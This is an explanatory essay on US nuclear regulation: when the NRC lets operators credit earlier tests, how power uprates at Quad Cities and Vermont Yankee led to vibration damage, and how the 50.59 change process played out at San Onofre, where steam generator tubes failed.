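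Sanmen Unit 1 in China passed all nine tests, and Sanmen Unit 2 and Haiyang Unit 1 also passed the two required on three plants. Southern had planned to run the tests at Vogtle, but in August 2018 it began asking the NRC to accept the Chinese results instead. Nobody commented on the first request during the 30-day public comment period, according to the NRC's *Crediting Previously Completed First Plant and First Three Plant Tests* (2019).

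The water tank test shows how the argument worked. A heat exchanger sits in the tank, connected to the reactor's cooling system. If the pumps stop, hot water from the reactor rises into the exchanger, gives up heat to the tank, becomes denser and sinks back. The flow settles where the push from the difference in density equals the friction in the pipes. Roughly,

$$\dot m = \sqrt{\frac{\Delta\rho\, g\, h}{R}}$$

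where $\dot m$ is the flow, $\Delta\rho$ the difference in density, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, $h$ the height over which it acts and $R$ the resistance of the pipes. If a builder made the resistance 10 percent higher and nothing else changed, the flow would fall by about 5 percent. The color of the building or the nationality of the crew would make no difference.

Southern Nuclear's *Request for License Amendment* gives a similar account of which attributes matter: the design of the heat exchanger and its piping, the exchanger's position relative to the reactor and steam generators, and the volume of water in the tank. Vogtle had ITAAC entries for the exchanger's elevation, the routing of its pipes and the tank's volume. The Chinese test therefore provided evidence about the design, and measurements at Vogtle would show whether the plant had been built to that design.

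Southern also had to show that the Chinese results were reliable. It compared China's quality assurance rules with the NRC's, reviewed the test procedures line by line, and sent two employees to watch testing at Sanmen Unit 2. It found some inconsistencies in the procedures but concluded that none affected the results. Westinghouse searched for design changes made only at the Chinese plants and found none that altered a critical attribute.

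This comparison was thorough, but Westinghouse supplied much of the evidence, having designed the reactors, written the acceptance criteria and analyzed the test data. Nuclear regulators who cooperate through the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP) had published 21 preconditions for using another reactor's test result, including an independent panel of experts for tests of critical safety functions. MDEP's *Technical Report on Lessons Learnt from Implementation of the Common Position* (2021) found that Vogtle had not met this precondition, partly because Southern did not decide to use the results until much of the testing was over. Vogtle also lacked a statement from Westinghouse on whether later plants could skip the tests, and nobody had considered the experience that its operators would miss.

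MDEP concluded that US regulations required none of these and that safety did not depend on them. It recommended making the panel optional and dropping the precondition about operators' experience, because operators would learn enough from training and the remaining tests. That may be right for such specialized tests, but the NRC was one of the three regulators behind the report, so it was helping to assess its own decision.

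One waiver can also depend on a test that the licensee later asks to skip. At Vogtle in 2018, Southern Nuclear supported its water tank request partly by promising two other tests of the heat exchanger, one with natural circulation and one with the pumps running. It later asked the NRC to remove the preoperational natural circulation test too. Each request might be reasonable on its own, but the NRC also needs to check whether the second removes part of the support for the first.

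Future American AP1000s could add another step to the comparison. Westinghouse has proposed making Vogtle Unit 4 the US reference plant, according to NucNet's *US NRC Approves Exemption Request for Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that Southern and Westinghouse made numerous changes to the certified design while building Vogtle. Even if a new plant is very similar to Vogtle, and Vogtle to Sanmen, the new plant could differ from Sanmen in a way that matters. Its owner should therefore compare it directly with the plants that ran the tests.

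### Tripping a plant on purpose after a power uprate

An operator can also use a reactor's own past tests as evidence for skipping a new one. A power uprate raises an operating plant's maximum power, and the largest kind, an extended uprate, can add up to 20 percent. The plant passed its original startup tests, but at lower power and often with different pumps, valves and controls.

NRC reviewers follow *Generic Guidelines for Extended Power Uprate Testing Programs* (2006), Section 14.2.1 of the agency's Standard Review Plan. By default, the licensee repeats every power ascension test it originally ran at 80 percent power or above, and any lower-power test whose result the uprate would invalidate. It can omit a test if it justifies the omission, and reviewers then consider seven factors: experience at other uprated plants, new physical effects or interactions, the limits of the computer models,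 operators' familiarity with the plant, the remaining safety margin, guidance from the reactor's designer, and risk.

Most of the dispute has been about large transient tests, in which operators deliberately cause a major disturbance at full power. In one test, they close all the main steam isolation valves at once, which traps steam in a boiling-water reactor and raises its pressure. In another, they suddenly cut off steam to the turbine. General Electric wanted to drop such tests from its standard program for power uprates that leave the reactor's pressure unchanged. In 2003 the NRC refused to allow this for all plants at once and said it would decide case by case.

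TVA wanted to omit both tests at Browns Ferry Unit 1 in Alabama, which had been shut down since 1985. It planned to restart the unit and raise its power limit from 3,293 to 3,952 MW. TVA's *Response to NRC's Request for Additional Information* (2005) argued that similar plants had already been through these disturbances. Unit 2 at the same site had tripped at 105 percent of its original power in 1999, 2001, 2002 and 2004. Each time, four to eight relief valves opened initially and all systems responded as expected. Hatch Unit 2 in Georgia had also behaved as designed when its steam isolation valves closed at 113 percent.

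This experience was relevant, but none of it was at 120 percent power. Unit 1's new limit was 14 percent above the power at which Unit 2 had tripped. For the isolation valve test, the Hatch event was the only one TVA cited from an uprated plant. Reviewers also had to consider problems at uprated plants, such as the damaged steam dryers at Quad Cities in Illinois, although a trip test might not have revealed that kind of damage.

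TVA's second argument was that the uprate did not affect the equipment that mattered most. The logic that triggers a trip would stay the same, and the control rods would go in about as fast as before. The isolation valves, feedwater pumps and turbine controls were changing, but TVA would test them individually, and the digital turbine controls would closely resemble those on Units 2 and 3. Testing parts individually is a good way to find a slow valve or a weak pump, but it is less likely to reveal a problem that appears only when everything responds at once. This is why the NRC's guidance emphasizes equipment that has to work together.

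TVA also pointed out that the test would be much milder than the accident in its safety analysis. The analysis assumed that the rods would go in only after a signal from rising neutron levels, whereas in the test they would go in as soon as the valves began to close. That difference alone would reduce the pressure rise by about 100 psi. A lower starting pressure, the valves' actual closing behavior and an extra working relief valve would take off roughly another 44 psi. Passing the test would therefore not show directly that the reactor could survive the analyzed accident.

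But engineers could still use the test to check the computer model, by entering the milder conditions, predicting the pressure and comparing the prediction with the measurement. The NRC asks for predictions of this kind, based on the plant's expected condition instead of the pessimistic assumptions in an accident analysis. TVA replied that the NRC had already approved the models and that their developers had checked them against data from other boiling-water reactors. Whether that is enough depends on how much the new conditions differ from those in the data.

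Finally, TVA argued that a deliberate trip would put unnecessary stress on the plant and carry a small risk. That is true, but the plant would probably trip before long anyway. There were four trips in the roughly six years since Unit 2's smaller uprate, or about 0.67 a year. If trips occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next year is $1 - e^{-0.67}$, or about 49 percent. A planned test would let TVA choose the time, install extra instruments and have specialists ready. The NRC similarly says that a controlled trip can expose hidden faults, and it does not accept a risk argument as the only basis for skipping a test.

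TVA eventually replaced this application with a new one, which the NRC approved in August 2017. At Vermont Yankee, the dispute went to a hearing. The New England Coalition, an antinuclear group, argued that the NRC should not allow a 20 percent uprate unless the owner, Entergy, performed large transient tests. The NRC staff approved the uprate in March 2006 without requiring those tests, and the licensing board ruled for Entergy later that year.

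The staff did require a narrower test at Vermont Yankee. Entergy had to show at the new power level that losing one condensate pump would not cut off all the water to the reactor. A plant needs more water at higher power, so it has less spare pumping capacity, and the original tests could not show whether enough remained. This seems a sensible compromise because it avoided repeating a whole test program but still checked something the uprate had clearly changed.

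### Results from government demonstration reactors

On October 22, 2026, the NRC finalized the rule on demonstration reactors mentioned earlier (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). An applicant for a commercial license can now cite a previous authorization by the Department of Energy or the Department of War to help show that the design's safety features work. The design must also have been tested and shown to function safely.

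Applicants could already use tests and experience under 50.43(e). The new rule lets them refer directly to another department's authorization, which includes that department's judgment as well as the data. Executive Order 14300 directs the NRC to focus on risks from the new commercial use and not to revisit risks the other department has addressed. This saves the NRC from repeating sound work but makes it less likely to catch a mistake in the first review.

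To get approval under the rule, the applicant must still explain how the earlier authorization satisfies the NRC's own requirements. It must address differences in design, site and hazards, as well as any changes in how the design functions or in the assumptions behind its safety case. The NRC has proposed a similar provision for microreactors.

Size could be one of the most important changes, because a demonstration reactor can be much smaller than the commercial version. Suppose a small reactor loses its decay heat through its vessel wall. If the company doubles every dimension and keeps the same power per liter of core, the reactor produces eight times as much heat but has only four times as much wall area, so each square meter must carry twice the heat. The large reactor could overheat even if a small one with the same proportions passed its cooling test easily.

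A demonstration reactor that runs for only a few months may never reach an equilibrium core, and corrosion and radiation have little time to weaken its materials. The applicant would need other evidence about how the core behaves at equilibrium and how the materials degrade.

Applicants can only address the differences they recognize between their reactor and the one that passed the test. The engineers who predicted when Japan's high-temperature reactor would go critical did not correctly account for impurities in its graphite. If a company bought graphite for its commercial reactor from a different supplier, the impurities could differ even if the design stayed the same.

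## What can go wrong when an approved reactor is pushed to higher power?

Vibration that was harmless at every power level a reactor has run at before can become damaging at a higher one. This happened at Quad Cities, an Illinois plant with two boiling-water reactors. After its owner, Exelon, raised the power in 2002, vibration cracked large steel structures inside both reactors and wore out safety valves. Several repairs failed because engineers had not found the vibration's source.

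The NRC distinguishes three kinds of power uprate. The smallest, under 2 percent, come from measuring the reactor's power more accurately. Stretch uprates typically go up to 7 percent and don't usually require major changes to the plant. Extended uprates usually do require major changes. Quad Cities received an extended uprate on December 21, 2001, when the NRC raised the power limit for each unit by 17.8 percent, from 2,511 to 2,957 MW. Exelon had used General Electric's standard method of analysis, and the NRC's advisory committee cited earlier uprates at Monticello, Hatch and Duane Arnold as precedents.

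### The first dryer failure

A steam dryer is a stainless-steel assembly near the top of a boiling-water reactor's vessel. Its vanes catch water droplets in the steam and drain them back before the steam reaches the turbine. The dryer has no safety function, but it has to stay in one piece because fragments could enter the steam lines or fall into the reactor. Plants track its condition partly through moisture carryover, the percentage of water still in the steam after drying.

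According to an NRC special inspection report (2003), Unit 2 went to higher power first. Power ascension tests from March 6 to 14, 2002, took the unit to 95.8 percent of its new limit. Moisture carryover was steady at about 0.03 percent, and in May the chemists switched from weekly to monthly samples.

On June 8, carryover rose to 0.30 percent, and the reactor's pressure, water level and steam flow changed unexpectedly. By June 20 carryover was 0.74 percent, and operators cut power to the old maximum. By July 11, pieces of the dryer had entered the steam lines, and flow readings there differed so much that operators could no longer be sure the safety systems would work, so they shut the reactor down that day.

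A quarter-inch-thick cover plate had broken from high-cycle fatigue, in which metal cracks after bending slightly very many times. Exelon concluded that pressure swings at around 180 cycles per second (Hz) had matched the plate's natural frequency. At that rate the plate would bend more than 15 million times a day. It could therefore survive an eight-day test program and still break within three months.

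### Repairs that didn't last

Exelon installed half-inch plates, which had a different natural frequency, and returned to uprated power on July 23. General Electric had analyzed only the area around the broken plate and had not studied in detail how the same or other pressure swings might affect the rest of the dryer.

Carryover began rising again in spring 2003. The chemists attributed one high reading to radioactive antimony in the sample, but later readings kept climbing. Exelon decided to reduce power if carryover exceeded 0.35 percent, which it did on May 28. Inspectors then found cracks about 90 inches long in the dryer's outer hood, along with broken braces and cracked tie bars. The half-inch cover plates were intact.

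This time engineers suspected slower pressure swings, below 50 Hz, because the damaged hood had a natural frequency of about 24 Hz. They installed one-inch plates and triangular stiffeners called gussets, which raised the hood's natural frequency to 67 Hz. NRC inspectors thought the repair would last at least until the next refueling, but noted that nobody had yet established the exact force on the dryer.

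Unit 1's dryer failed that autumn. According to the NRC (2004), a 6.5-by-9-inch piece was missing when Exelon opened the reactor in November. Workers never found it, but marks on a recirculation pump suggested that it had passed through. Exelon concluded that the piece was at the bottom of the reactor vessel, evaluated the risk, and restarted the unit on November 29 with the metal still inside. The NRC considered it very unlikely that loose parts would prevent a safe shutdown.

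In March 2004, after about eight months at uprated power, Unit 2's dryer had cracks at the gussets from the 2003 repair. The NRC's *Summary of Telephone Conference with Exelon* lists ten staff concerns. For example, Exelon had checked the latest repairs against a steady load, although vibration was causing the damage. It had also estimated a load that would explain the cracks, but this did not establish the largest load the dryer might face. Its test plan included no measurements on the dryer itself. The staff said Exelon was still relying mainly on "questionable analyses". Both units ran at their old power from early 2004 until mid-2005, while Exelon obtained new dryers.

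### The relief valves

The vibration also damaged equipment that did have a safety function. Each unit has four electromatic relief valves, which release steam to lower the reactor's pressure in an emergency so that low-pressure pumps can inject cooling water. In November 2003, technicians found that a small vent pipe on one of Unit 1's valves had sheared off and that the valve's actuator, the mechanism that opens it, was badly worn. Exelon concluded that the root cause was poor instructions for installing the pipe.

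It then tested actuators on a shaker table (NRC, 2006). Engineers estimated that four hours on the table produced as much wear as five months at uprated power. An actuator with harder parts showed little wear after 20 hours, so they concluded that it would last a full 24-month fuel cycle. But the table moved in only one direction, while the real valves shook in three. For the endurance test, the engineers also mounted the actuator alone, without the valve body.

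The harder parts lasted about six months. In December 2005, an intermittent electrical fault led workers to inspect one of Unit 2's valves, and they found its actuator severely damaged. All four valves on each unit showed some damage, and one on each unit would not operate properly when tested. The NRC called the discovery "fortuitous", because without the electrical fault the wear would probably have continued. In a later inspection, the NRC found that the plant had failed to establish design controls to ensure the actuators could withstand the extra vibration.

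Higher power did not explain all of the damage. Exelon put rebuilt actuators into Unit 2 and kept it at the old power level, but one actuator failed a test two weeks later. A notch had worn into its plunger, apparently made worse by how tightly workers had fastened a bolt.

### How a closed valve can shake a steam dryer

Exelon installed Unit 2's new dryer in May 2005, with sensors to measure vibration and pressure. Continuum Dynamics' *Bounding Methodology to Predict Full Scale Steam Dryer Loads from In-Plant Measurements* (2006) used data from 27 pressure sensor locations on the dryer. These and other measurements led engineers to the short pipes that connect the relief and safety valves to the steam lines.

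When a valve is closed, the pipe leading to it is a dead end full of steam. Steam rushing past its mouth forms vortices at a regular rate, much as air does when someone blows across the top of a bottle. Their frequency is

$$f = \frac{St\,U}{d}$$

where $U$ is the speed of the steam, $d$ is the diameter of the mouth, and $St$ is the Strouhal number, which depends on the shape of the opening. The steam in the dead end also has a natural frequency, roughly $c/4L$, where $c$ is the speed of sound and $L$ is the length of the pipe. If the two frequencies match, each vortex pushes the steam at the right moment to enlarge the swing. There is very little damping, so the pressure swings become large, and they travel along the steam line to the dryer.

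As an illustration, take a branch with a natural frequency of 150 Hz, $d = 0.15$ m and $St = 0.4$. Resonance occurs at

$$U = \frac{150 \times 0.15}{0.4} \approx 56 \text{ m/s}.$$

If the steam moves at 51 m/s at the old full power and speeds up in proportion to power, an 18 percent uprate takes it to 60 m/s. The resonance lies between the two. (Continuum Dynamics' figures for Unit 2 imply speeds of roughly 55 to 66 m/s.)

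A simple model of a vibrating system gives an idea of how sharp the effect is. If $r$ is the vortex frequency divided by the natural frequency, and the damping ratio $\zeta$ is 0.01, vortices of a given strength produce a pressure swing magnified by

$$A = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-r^2)^2 + (2\zeta r)^2}}.$$

| Power, as a share of the old limit | Steam speed | Vortex frequency | Magnification |
|---|---|---|---|
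| 50 percent | 25.5 m/s | 68 Hz | 1.3 |
| 75 percent | 38 m/s | 102 Hz | 1.9 |
| 100 percent | 51 m/s | 136 Hz | 5.6 |
| 105 percent | 54 m/s | 143 Hz | 10 |
| 110 percent | 56 m/s | 150 Hz | 48 |
| 118 percent | 60 m/s | 160 Hz | 7 |

An engineer who measured only at 100 and 118 percent power would see slightly more magnification at the higher level and would miss the peak. In real pipes, unlike in this model, steam that is oscillating strongly in the branch affects when the vortices form, so the resonance can persist over a range of speeds. A reactor could then run at its new full power for months with the resonance still present.

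Exelon eventually treated the source of the vibration by attaching acoustic side branches to the valve pipes, which changed the pipes' acoustic properties and added damping. *Quad Cities Unit 2 Main Steam Line Acoustic Source Identification*, a conference paper from Exelon's engineering department, reports that vibration at full uprated power was then lower than it had been at the old maximum power.

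By then the new dryer had cracked too. In March 2006, workers found a branching crack about 6 feet long in its lower skirt. Exelon's *Q2R18 Concerns Related to Steam Dryer* (2006) traces the crack to an accident during installation, when the dryer caught on its supports as a crane lifted it out of the vessel. The bent metal was less resistant to fatigue, and ordinary vibration during operation then cracked it. Exelon inspected the damage at the time and accepted it, but did not check the welds on the inside of the skirt.

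### Why the warning signs were hard to see

In the model, pressure swings are already magnified more than fivefold at the old full power. That could have given a warning, but only if someone had been recording rapid pressure changes in the right place. The moisture samples taken in March 2002 could reveal dryer damage, but not the vibration that later caused it.

A speaker at a 2004 meeting of the NRC's advisory committee recalled that reviewers had worried about faster flow mostly because of corrosion. The NRC acknowledged that licensees and its own staff had paid less attention to equipment without a safety function. Experience at other plants was also a poor guide. Small differences in steam line layout can shift a resonance or change its strength, so one could appear at Quad Cities even if Hatch had no trouble.

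*Snap, Crackle, Pop* (2004), a brief from the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), quotes Exelon as attributing the first failure to "a lack of industry experience and knowledge" of such vibration. UCS argued that Exelon was therefore running an experiment on its reactor. That seems right, though any first operation at a new power level is partly an experiment. The stronger criticism is that Exelon had few instruments in place that could help explain the result. The industry was also not wholly ignorant, since its representatives told the NRC that some dryers had cracked in the early years of other plants.

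### Vermont Yankee climbs in smaller steps

The next prominent case was Vermont Yankee, where the NRC approved a 20 percent power increase, from 1,593 to 1,912 MW, on March 2, 2006. Entergy had predicted low loads on the dryer and a significant margin against fatigue, but the NRC did not rely on this prediction alone. The letter issuing the license amendment, *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Station* (Ennis, 2006), set conditions for raising the power.

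Entergy had to read 32 strain gauges on the steam lines every hour. The gauges measured how the pipes stretched as the pressure inside them fluctuated. The company had to stop for 24 hours at 105, 110 and 115 percent of the old power limit to inspect the plant and evaluate the dryer. Each time, it had to send its evaluation to the NRC and wait 96 hours after the agency confirmed receipt. Under the license, Entergy could then raise power without the NRC's approval, but it promised not to if the staff identified a safety concern.

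Between those stops, Entergy's procedure limited the climb to 16 MW an hour and required a four-hour pause every 40 MW. *Staff Technical Basis for Continued Power Ascension of Vermont Yankee* (Manoly, 2006), an NRC memo, explains how the company judged the readings. A computer model converted strain in the pipes into stress on the dryer. Engineers drew two limit curves showing how much strain was acceptable at each frequency. Entergy had to reduce power if the readings reached the Level 1 curve, which was based on an engineering code's fatigue limit of 13,600 psi. The Level 2 curve was based on 80 percent of that stress, or 10,880 psi, and if the readings reached it, the company had to stop raising power for an evaluation.

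Entergy began raising power on March 4. The next day, at 105 percent, the signal from one steam line reached the Level 2 curve. Entergy stayed at that power while it improved its model and measuring equipment. It calculated a stress of about 2,900 psi at the most heavily loaded point, well below the code limit. Because its measurements were now more precise, it raised the limit curves. The NRC staff reviewed the work with help from Argonne National Laboratory, and on March 31 said they did not object to an increase to 110 percent.

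The readings at 110 percent were within the limits. On April 6, at 112.5 percent, a resonance peak at 143 Hz reached the Level 2 curve. In a second memo with the same title, Manoly (2006) reports that Entergy raised one of the model's uncertainty allowances from 15 to 25 percent. The company then redrew the curves again. The new curves were generally stricter but allowed higher peaks at the resonance frequencies, which added little to the total stress. The calculated stress was now about 3,300 psi. On April 21 the staff did not object to 115 percent, and the plant later reached 120 percent.

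Entergy thus changed its limits twice after reaching them, much as TVA later rewrote some of its criteria at Watts Bar. The 13,600 psi limit stayed the same, and the staff could compare the new curves with measurements from Quad Cities, where dryers had broken. However, the accuracy of the stress figures depended on the model, because Vermont Yankee had no sensors on the dryer itself.

The NRC broadened this scrutiny in 2007, when it revised Regulatory Guide 1.20, its guidance on vibration in a reactor's internal parts, to cover steam dryers and the harmful effects of faster flow. Nuclear Engineering International's *Upgrading & Uprating* (2010) reports that the agency wanted dryer analysis and tests for uprates above 2 percent. In the same article, John Hosler of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, cautions that uprates do not always cause dryer problems. The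 crack in Quad Cities' new dryer is an example of a problem that did not come from an uprate.

### Smaller steps or better measurements?

Vermont Yankee's experience partly supports the idea that raising power in steps misses whatever happens between them. The signal was acceptable at the 110 percent stop but reached its limit before the 115 percent stop, so Entergy might have learned of it later if it had measured only at the levels named in the license. Smaller steps helped, but the hourly readings probably helped more. Power rose by 16 MW an hour, so it increased by only about 1 percent of the old limit between readings, which made a peak much less likely to be missed.

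The other lesson, which has stronger evidence, is that raising power in steps works if engineers measure the right thing at each step. If Exelon had raised power at Vermont Yankee's pace in 2002 but measured only moisture, it would probably still have found nothing, because the plate took months to break. A pressure or strain gauge can detect the vibration within hours, before it has done much damage.

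But Entergy knew to measure vibration in the steam lines because dryers had already broken at Quad Cities. Even after those failures, choosing what to measure was hard. In late 2005, Quad Cities Unit 2 had the only instrumented dryer among operating American boiling-water reactors, yet the unit's relief valves were wearing out without anyone noticing.

Engineers can guard against some of this by inspecting equipment after it has run at the new power level for a while. Vermont Yankee's license required Entergy to inspect the dryer at each of the next three scheduled refueling outages, beginning in spring 2007. If an inspection found an unacceptable fatigue crack, the strict monitoring rules would continue for another full operating cycle.

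## Which changes may an operator make without asking again?

Exelon and Entergy needed the NRC's approval to raise power because a reactor's license states its maximum power. Operators also replace pumps, rewrite procedures and switch computer programs, and most of these changes don't alter the license. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a licensee may make such a change without asking the NRC for a license amendment unless the change meets one of eight criteria or would alter the plant's technical specifications, which are the operating limits and inspection requirements attached to the license.

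### The eight criteria

Engineers judge a change against the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and explains how it would withstand accidents. According to eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, the licensee must get an amendment first if the change would:

1. make an accident covered in the report more frequent, by more than a minimal amount;
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more likely, by more than a minimal amount;
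3. make the consequences of such an accident worse, by more than a minimal amount;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction worse, by more than a minimal amount;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains fission products, such as the metal cladding around the fuel;
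8. depart from a method of analysis that the report uses to show the plant is safe.

Engineers first screen the change by asking whether it affects a function that the plant was designed to perform, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. Repainting a corridor doesn't, but replacing a pump with one that starts more slowly might, so the engineers would go through all eight criteria in a written evaluation. The licensee keeps the evaluation on file and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years, so the NRC may learn of a change long after the licensee has made it.

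The rule doesn't define "minimal", but the NRC worked out a test for radiation doses when it wrote the present criteria in 1999. An increase is minimal if it uses up no more than 10 percent of the gap between the calculated dose and the regulatory limit. Suppose the calculated dose from an accident is 5 rem and the limit is 25. The gap is 20, so the licensee may make a change that raises the dose by 2 rem, to 7. The gap is then 18, and the next change may add 1.8. After $n$ such changes, the remaining gap is

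$$20 \times 0.9^n \text{ rem},$$

which is less than half the original gap after seven changes. The dose never reaches the limit, and for some accidents a lower ceiling in the NRC's review guidance would stop the licensee sooner. But no single step would require approval, because each evaluation starts from the report as earlier changes have left it. In 1999 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained that the 10 percent figure lacked sufficient justification. It also wanted the staff to explain how they would manage incremental changes.

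The eighth criterion applies even if nothing in the plant changes. Suppose one computer program predicts that an accident would raise containment pressure to 52 psi, against a limit of 55, and a newer program predicts 47. The plant appears to have gained 5 psi of margin, which the licensee could use to justify other changes. The licensee may adjust part of an existing method without asking the NRC if the results are essentially the same or conservative, meaning less favorable to the plant. It may also switch to a different method if the NRC has already approved that method for the purpose.

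### New steam generators at San Onofre

The best-known dispute over 50.59 concerns the San Onofre plant in California. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in two pressurized-water reactors there, Unit 2 in 2010 and Unit 3 in 2011. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the water around them. The tubes keep radioactive reactor water out of the steam that goes to the turbine. If one bursts, radioactive material can bypass the containment building and escape.

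Edison treated the project as largely a like-for-like replacement, but the new generators, made by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, differed from the old ones in several ways. The NRC special inspection team's report, *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), describes the differences.

| Feature | Original | Replacement | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes in each generator | 9,350, of Alloy 600 | 9,727, of Alloy 690 | Alloy 690 resists corrosion better but conducts heat less well, so the generator needs more tube surface |
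| Center of the tube bundle | A supporting cylinder | More tubes, with a thicker plate holding their ends | Make room for tubes and remove an area where fast flow had worn them |
| Supports for the straight parts | Carbon steel grids | Stainless steel plates with shaped holes | Reduce corrosion and deposits |
| Supports at the top | Diagonal bars and vertical straps | V-shaped anti-vibration bars that rest on the tubes | Avoid the wear that the old bars caused |
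| Shape of the tubes | Some U-shaped, some with two square bends | All U-shaped | Easier to make, support and inspect |

Each change had a sensible purpose, and the NRC team noted that such changes are common in replacement generators. Together they produced a large, tightly packed bundle with a new support system at the top. Mitsubishi later said a contributing cause was that its design process had not required anyone to evaluate the combined effect of the changes.

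### The leak

On January 31, 2012, a radiation alarm at Unit 3 showed that reactor water was leaking into the steam. The leak was about 75 gallons a day, half of what the license allowed, but it was growing quickly, and the operators tripped the reactor within two and a half hours. Edison estimated that a member of the public received at most 0.0000452 millirem, against an annual limit of 100.

The damage inside was much more serious than the leak. After less than a year in service, each of Unit 3's two generators had more than 160 tubes that had rubbed against their neighbors. Some tubes that weren't leaking had lost as much as 99 percent of their wall thickness. Edison then tested suspect tubes at up to 5,300 psi, three times the normal pressure difference across them. Eight failed, all in the same generator. The tube that had leaked failed first, at 2,874 psi. According to the inspectors,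 three of the eight could not withstand the pressure expected if a main steam line broke.

Unit 2 was already shut down for refueling. It had run for about twice as long with its new generators, but a more sensitive inspection found only two tubes with shallow wear of this kind. The NRC required Edison to keep both units shut down until the NRC had accepted a plan to prevent further damage. Edison worked on a plan that included plugging tubes and running at reduced power, but on June 7, 2013, it told the NRC that it would retire both units.

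### Why the tubes hit each other

The cause was fluid-elastic instability. When steam and water flow across a bundle of tubes, a small movement of one tube changes the flow around it and its neighbors. The changed flow can push the tubes further. At low speeds, damping removes energy from the vibration faster than the flow adds it. Above a critical speed, the flow adds energy faster, and the vibration grows. Engineers estimate that speed with the Connors equation:

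$$U_c = K f D\sqrt{\frac{2\pi\zeta m}{\rho D^2}}$$

Here $f$ is the tube's natural frequency, $D$ its diameter, $m$ its mass per unit length, $\zeta$ its damping ratio, $\rho$ the density of the fluid and $K$ a constant from experiments. The actual speed divided by $U_c$ is the stability ratio, which must stay below 1. Fluid-elastic instability generally gets worse as flow speeds up, unlike the resonance at Quad Cities, which was strongest near a particular steam speed.

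Mitsubishi calculated stability ratios of no more than 0.5, which seemed to leave plenty of margin. But it based them on speeds from its computer program, FIT-III, that were much too low. For the only tube included in all three sets of calculations, FIT-III gave a peak speed of 2.5 meters per second, while an NRC analysis with another program, ATHOS, gave 5.2 and Mitsubishi's own ATHOS analysis gave 5.6.

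The NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection Report No. 99901030/2013-201, Notice of Nonconformance* (2013) traces the error to a misunderstanding inside Mitsubishi. Fluid speeds up as it squeezes between tubes, by a factor of $P/(P-D)$, where $P$ is the distance between the centers of the tubes. The vibration calculation needed the speed in the narrow gap, where $P$ was 1.0 inch. FIT-III reported the speed in a wider gap, where $P$ was 1.73 inches. With tubes 0.75 inches across, the two factors are

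$$\frac{1.0}{1.0-0.75} = 4.0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1.73}{1.73-0.75} \approx 1.77.$$

The calculated speed was therefore too low by a factor of about 2.3. Multiplying 2.5 meters per second by 2.3 gives about 5.7, very close to Mitsubishi's ATHOS result. The same correction would raise a stability ratio of 0.5 to about 1.1 if nothing else changed. The gap error may not explain the whole discrepancy, because some comparisons put the true speeds at three or four times FIT-III's figures.

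Mitsubishi's research center adapted FIT-III in 1992 for bundles with triangular spacing. Its engineers knew the program calculated the wide-gap speed, but the steam generator designers thought it calculated the narrow-gap speed, and the manual didn't specify which. Mitsubishi made the same mistake in designing triangular-spaced generators for five nuclear plants. Only San Onofre's developed the instability, presumably because the others had enough margin to absorb the error. Their good record would have made the program look more trustworthy than it was.

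Designers had also wrongly assumed that a tube was too stiff to vibrate within the plane of its U, so they concentrated on stopping it from vibrating sideways, out of that plane. San Onofre was the first operating American plant where in-plane instability made tubes hit each other. Mitsubishi thought Unit 3 suffered more because its parts were more uniform, so the bars pressed less firmly against the tubes than in Unit 2, where small irregularities had helped hold the tubes in place.

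### Did Edison need an amendment?

Edison had concluded that it needed amendments only for related changes to the technical specifications. It applied for these in 2008, and in 2009 the NRC approved new rules for inspecting and repairing tubes and a revised figure for the peak pressure an accident would cause in the containment building. Edison reviewed the steam generator design itself under its 50.59 process. After the leak, it emphasized the inspection team's conclusion that Edison had reviewed the design changes properly (Electricity Forum, *Southern California Edison receives nuclear inspection report*).

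The NRC team reached that conclusion about the major changes in July 2012, but it questioned two changes in methods of analysis. Edison had used a different computer program for one stress calculation and dropped one of the two programs used in another. Its written evaluation didn't show that the NRC had approved the new methods for those uses. Edison later showed that the NRC had approved them, so the agency treated the omission as a minor violation and decided that no amendment had been necessary.

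Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, disagreed and in June 2012 asked the NRC to make Edison apply for an amendment. It later asked the agency to suspend the plant's licenses until then. The group pointed out that Edison had told bidders to design generators that it could install without prior NRC approval. The NRC rejected the petition in October 2015, in its *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*. The plant had closed by then, so the requested orders were pointless, but the NRC also concluded that Edison had not needed an amendment. It saw nothing wrong with designing a replacement to meet the criteria, since its guidance allows a licensee to redesign a change so that it no longer needs approval.

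That answer is reasonable but incomplete. A company that redesigns a part to make it safer is doing what the rule encourages. The incentive becomes a problem if it also affects how engineers describe the differences between the old and new parts.

The NRC's Office of the Inspector General was less confident than the staff. Its report, *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), examined a 2009 inspection in which the NRC had accepted Edison's evaluation. The Inspector General found shortcomings in that inspection and "no assurance" that it had reached the correct conclusion, according to The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight*. This is weaker than a finding that Edison needed an amendment. *San Onofre Report Faults Oversight by Regulators* (Lee, 2014) reports that some officials went further, including a former regional administrator who considered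 the design essentially impossible to license.

The inquiry also gives reasons to doubt that inspections adequately replaced prior review. In passages copied on a blog, *NRC OIG's San Onofre Inspection Quotes* (2014), the leader of the inspection team says that the NRC offered no specific training on 50.59 and that its regions interpreted the inspection procedures differently.

Much of the dispute arises because the first two criteria depend on a prediction. The new tubes were much more likely to burst, but they would not have been if Mitsubishi's speeds had been right, and Edison's answer would then have been defensible. For a rough risk estimate, the NRC's analyst assumed that the damage had at least doubled the frequency of a tube rupture, an accident the plant's analysis already covered, and that increase is hard to call minimal. With the correct speeds, Edison would have had to redesign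 the generators or ask for an amendment.

### Would a review have caught the error?

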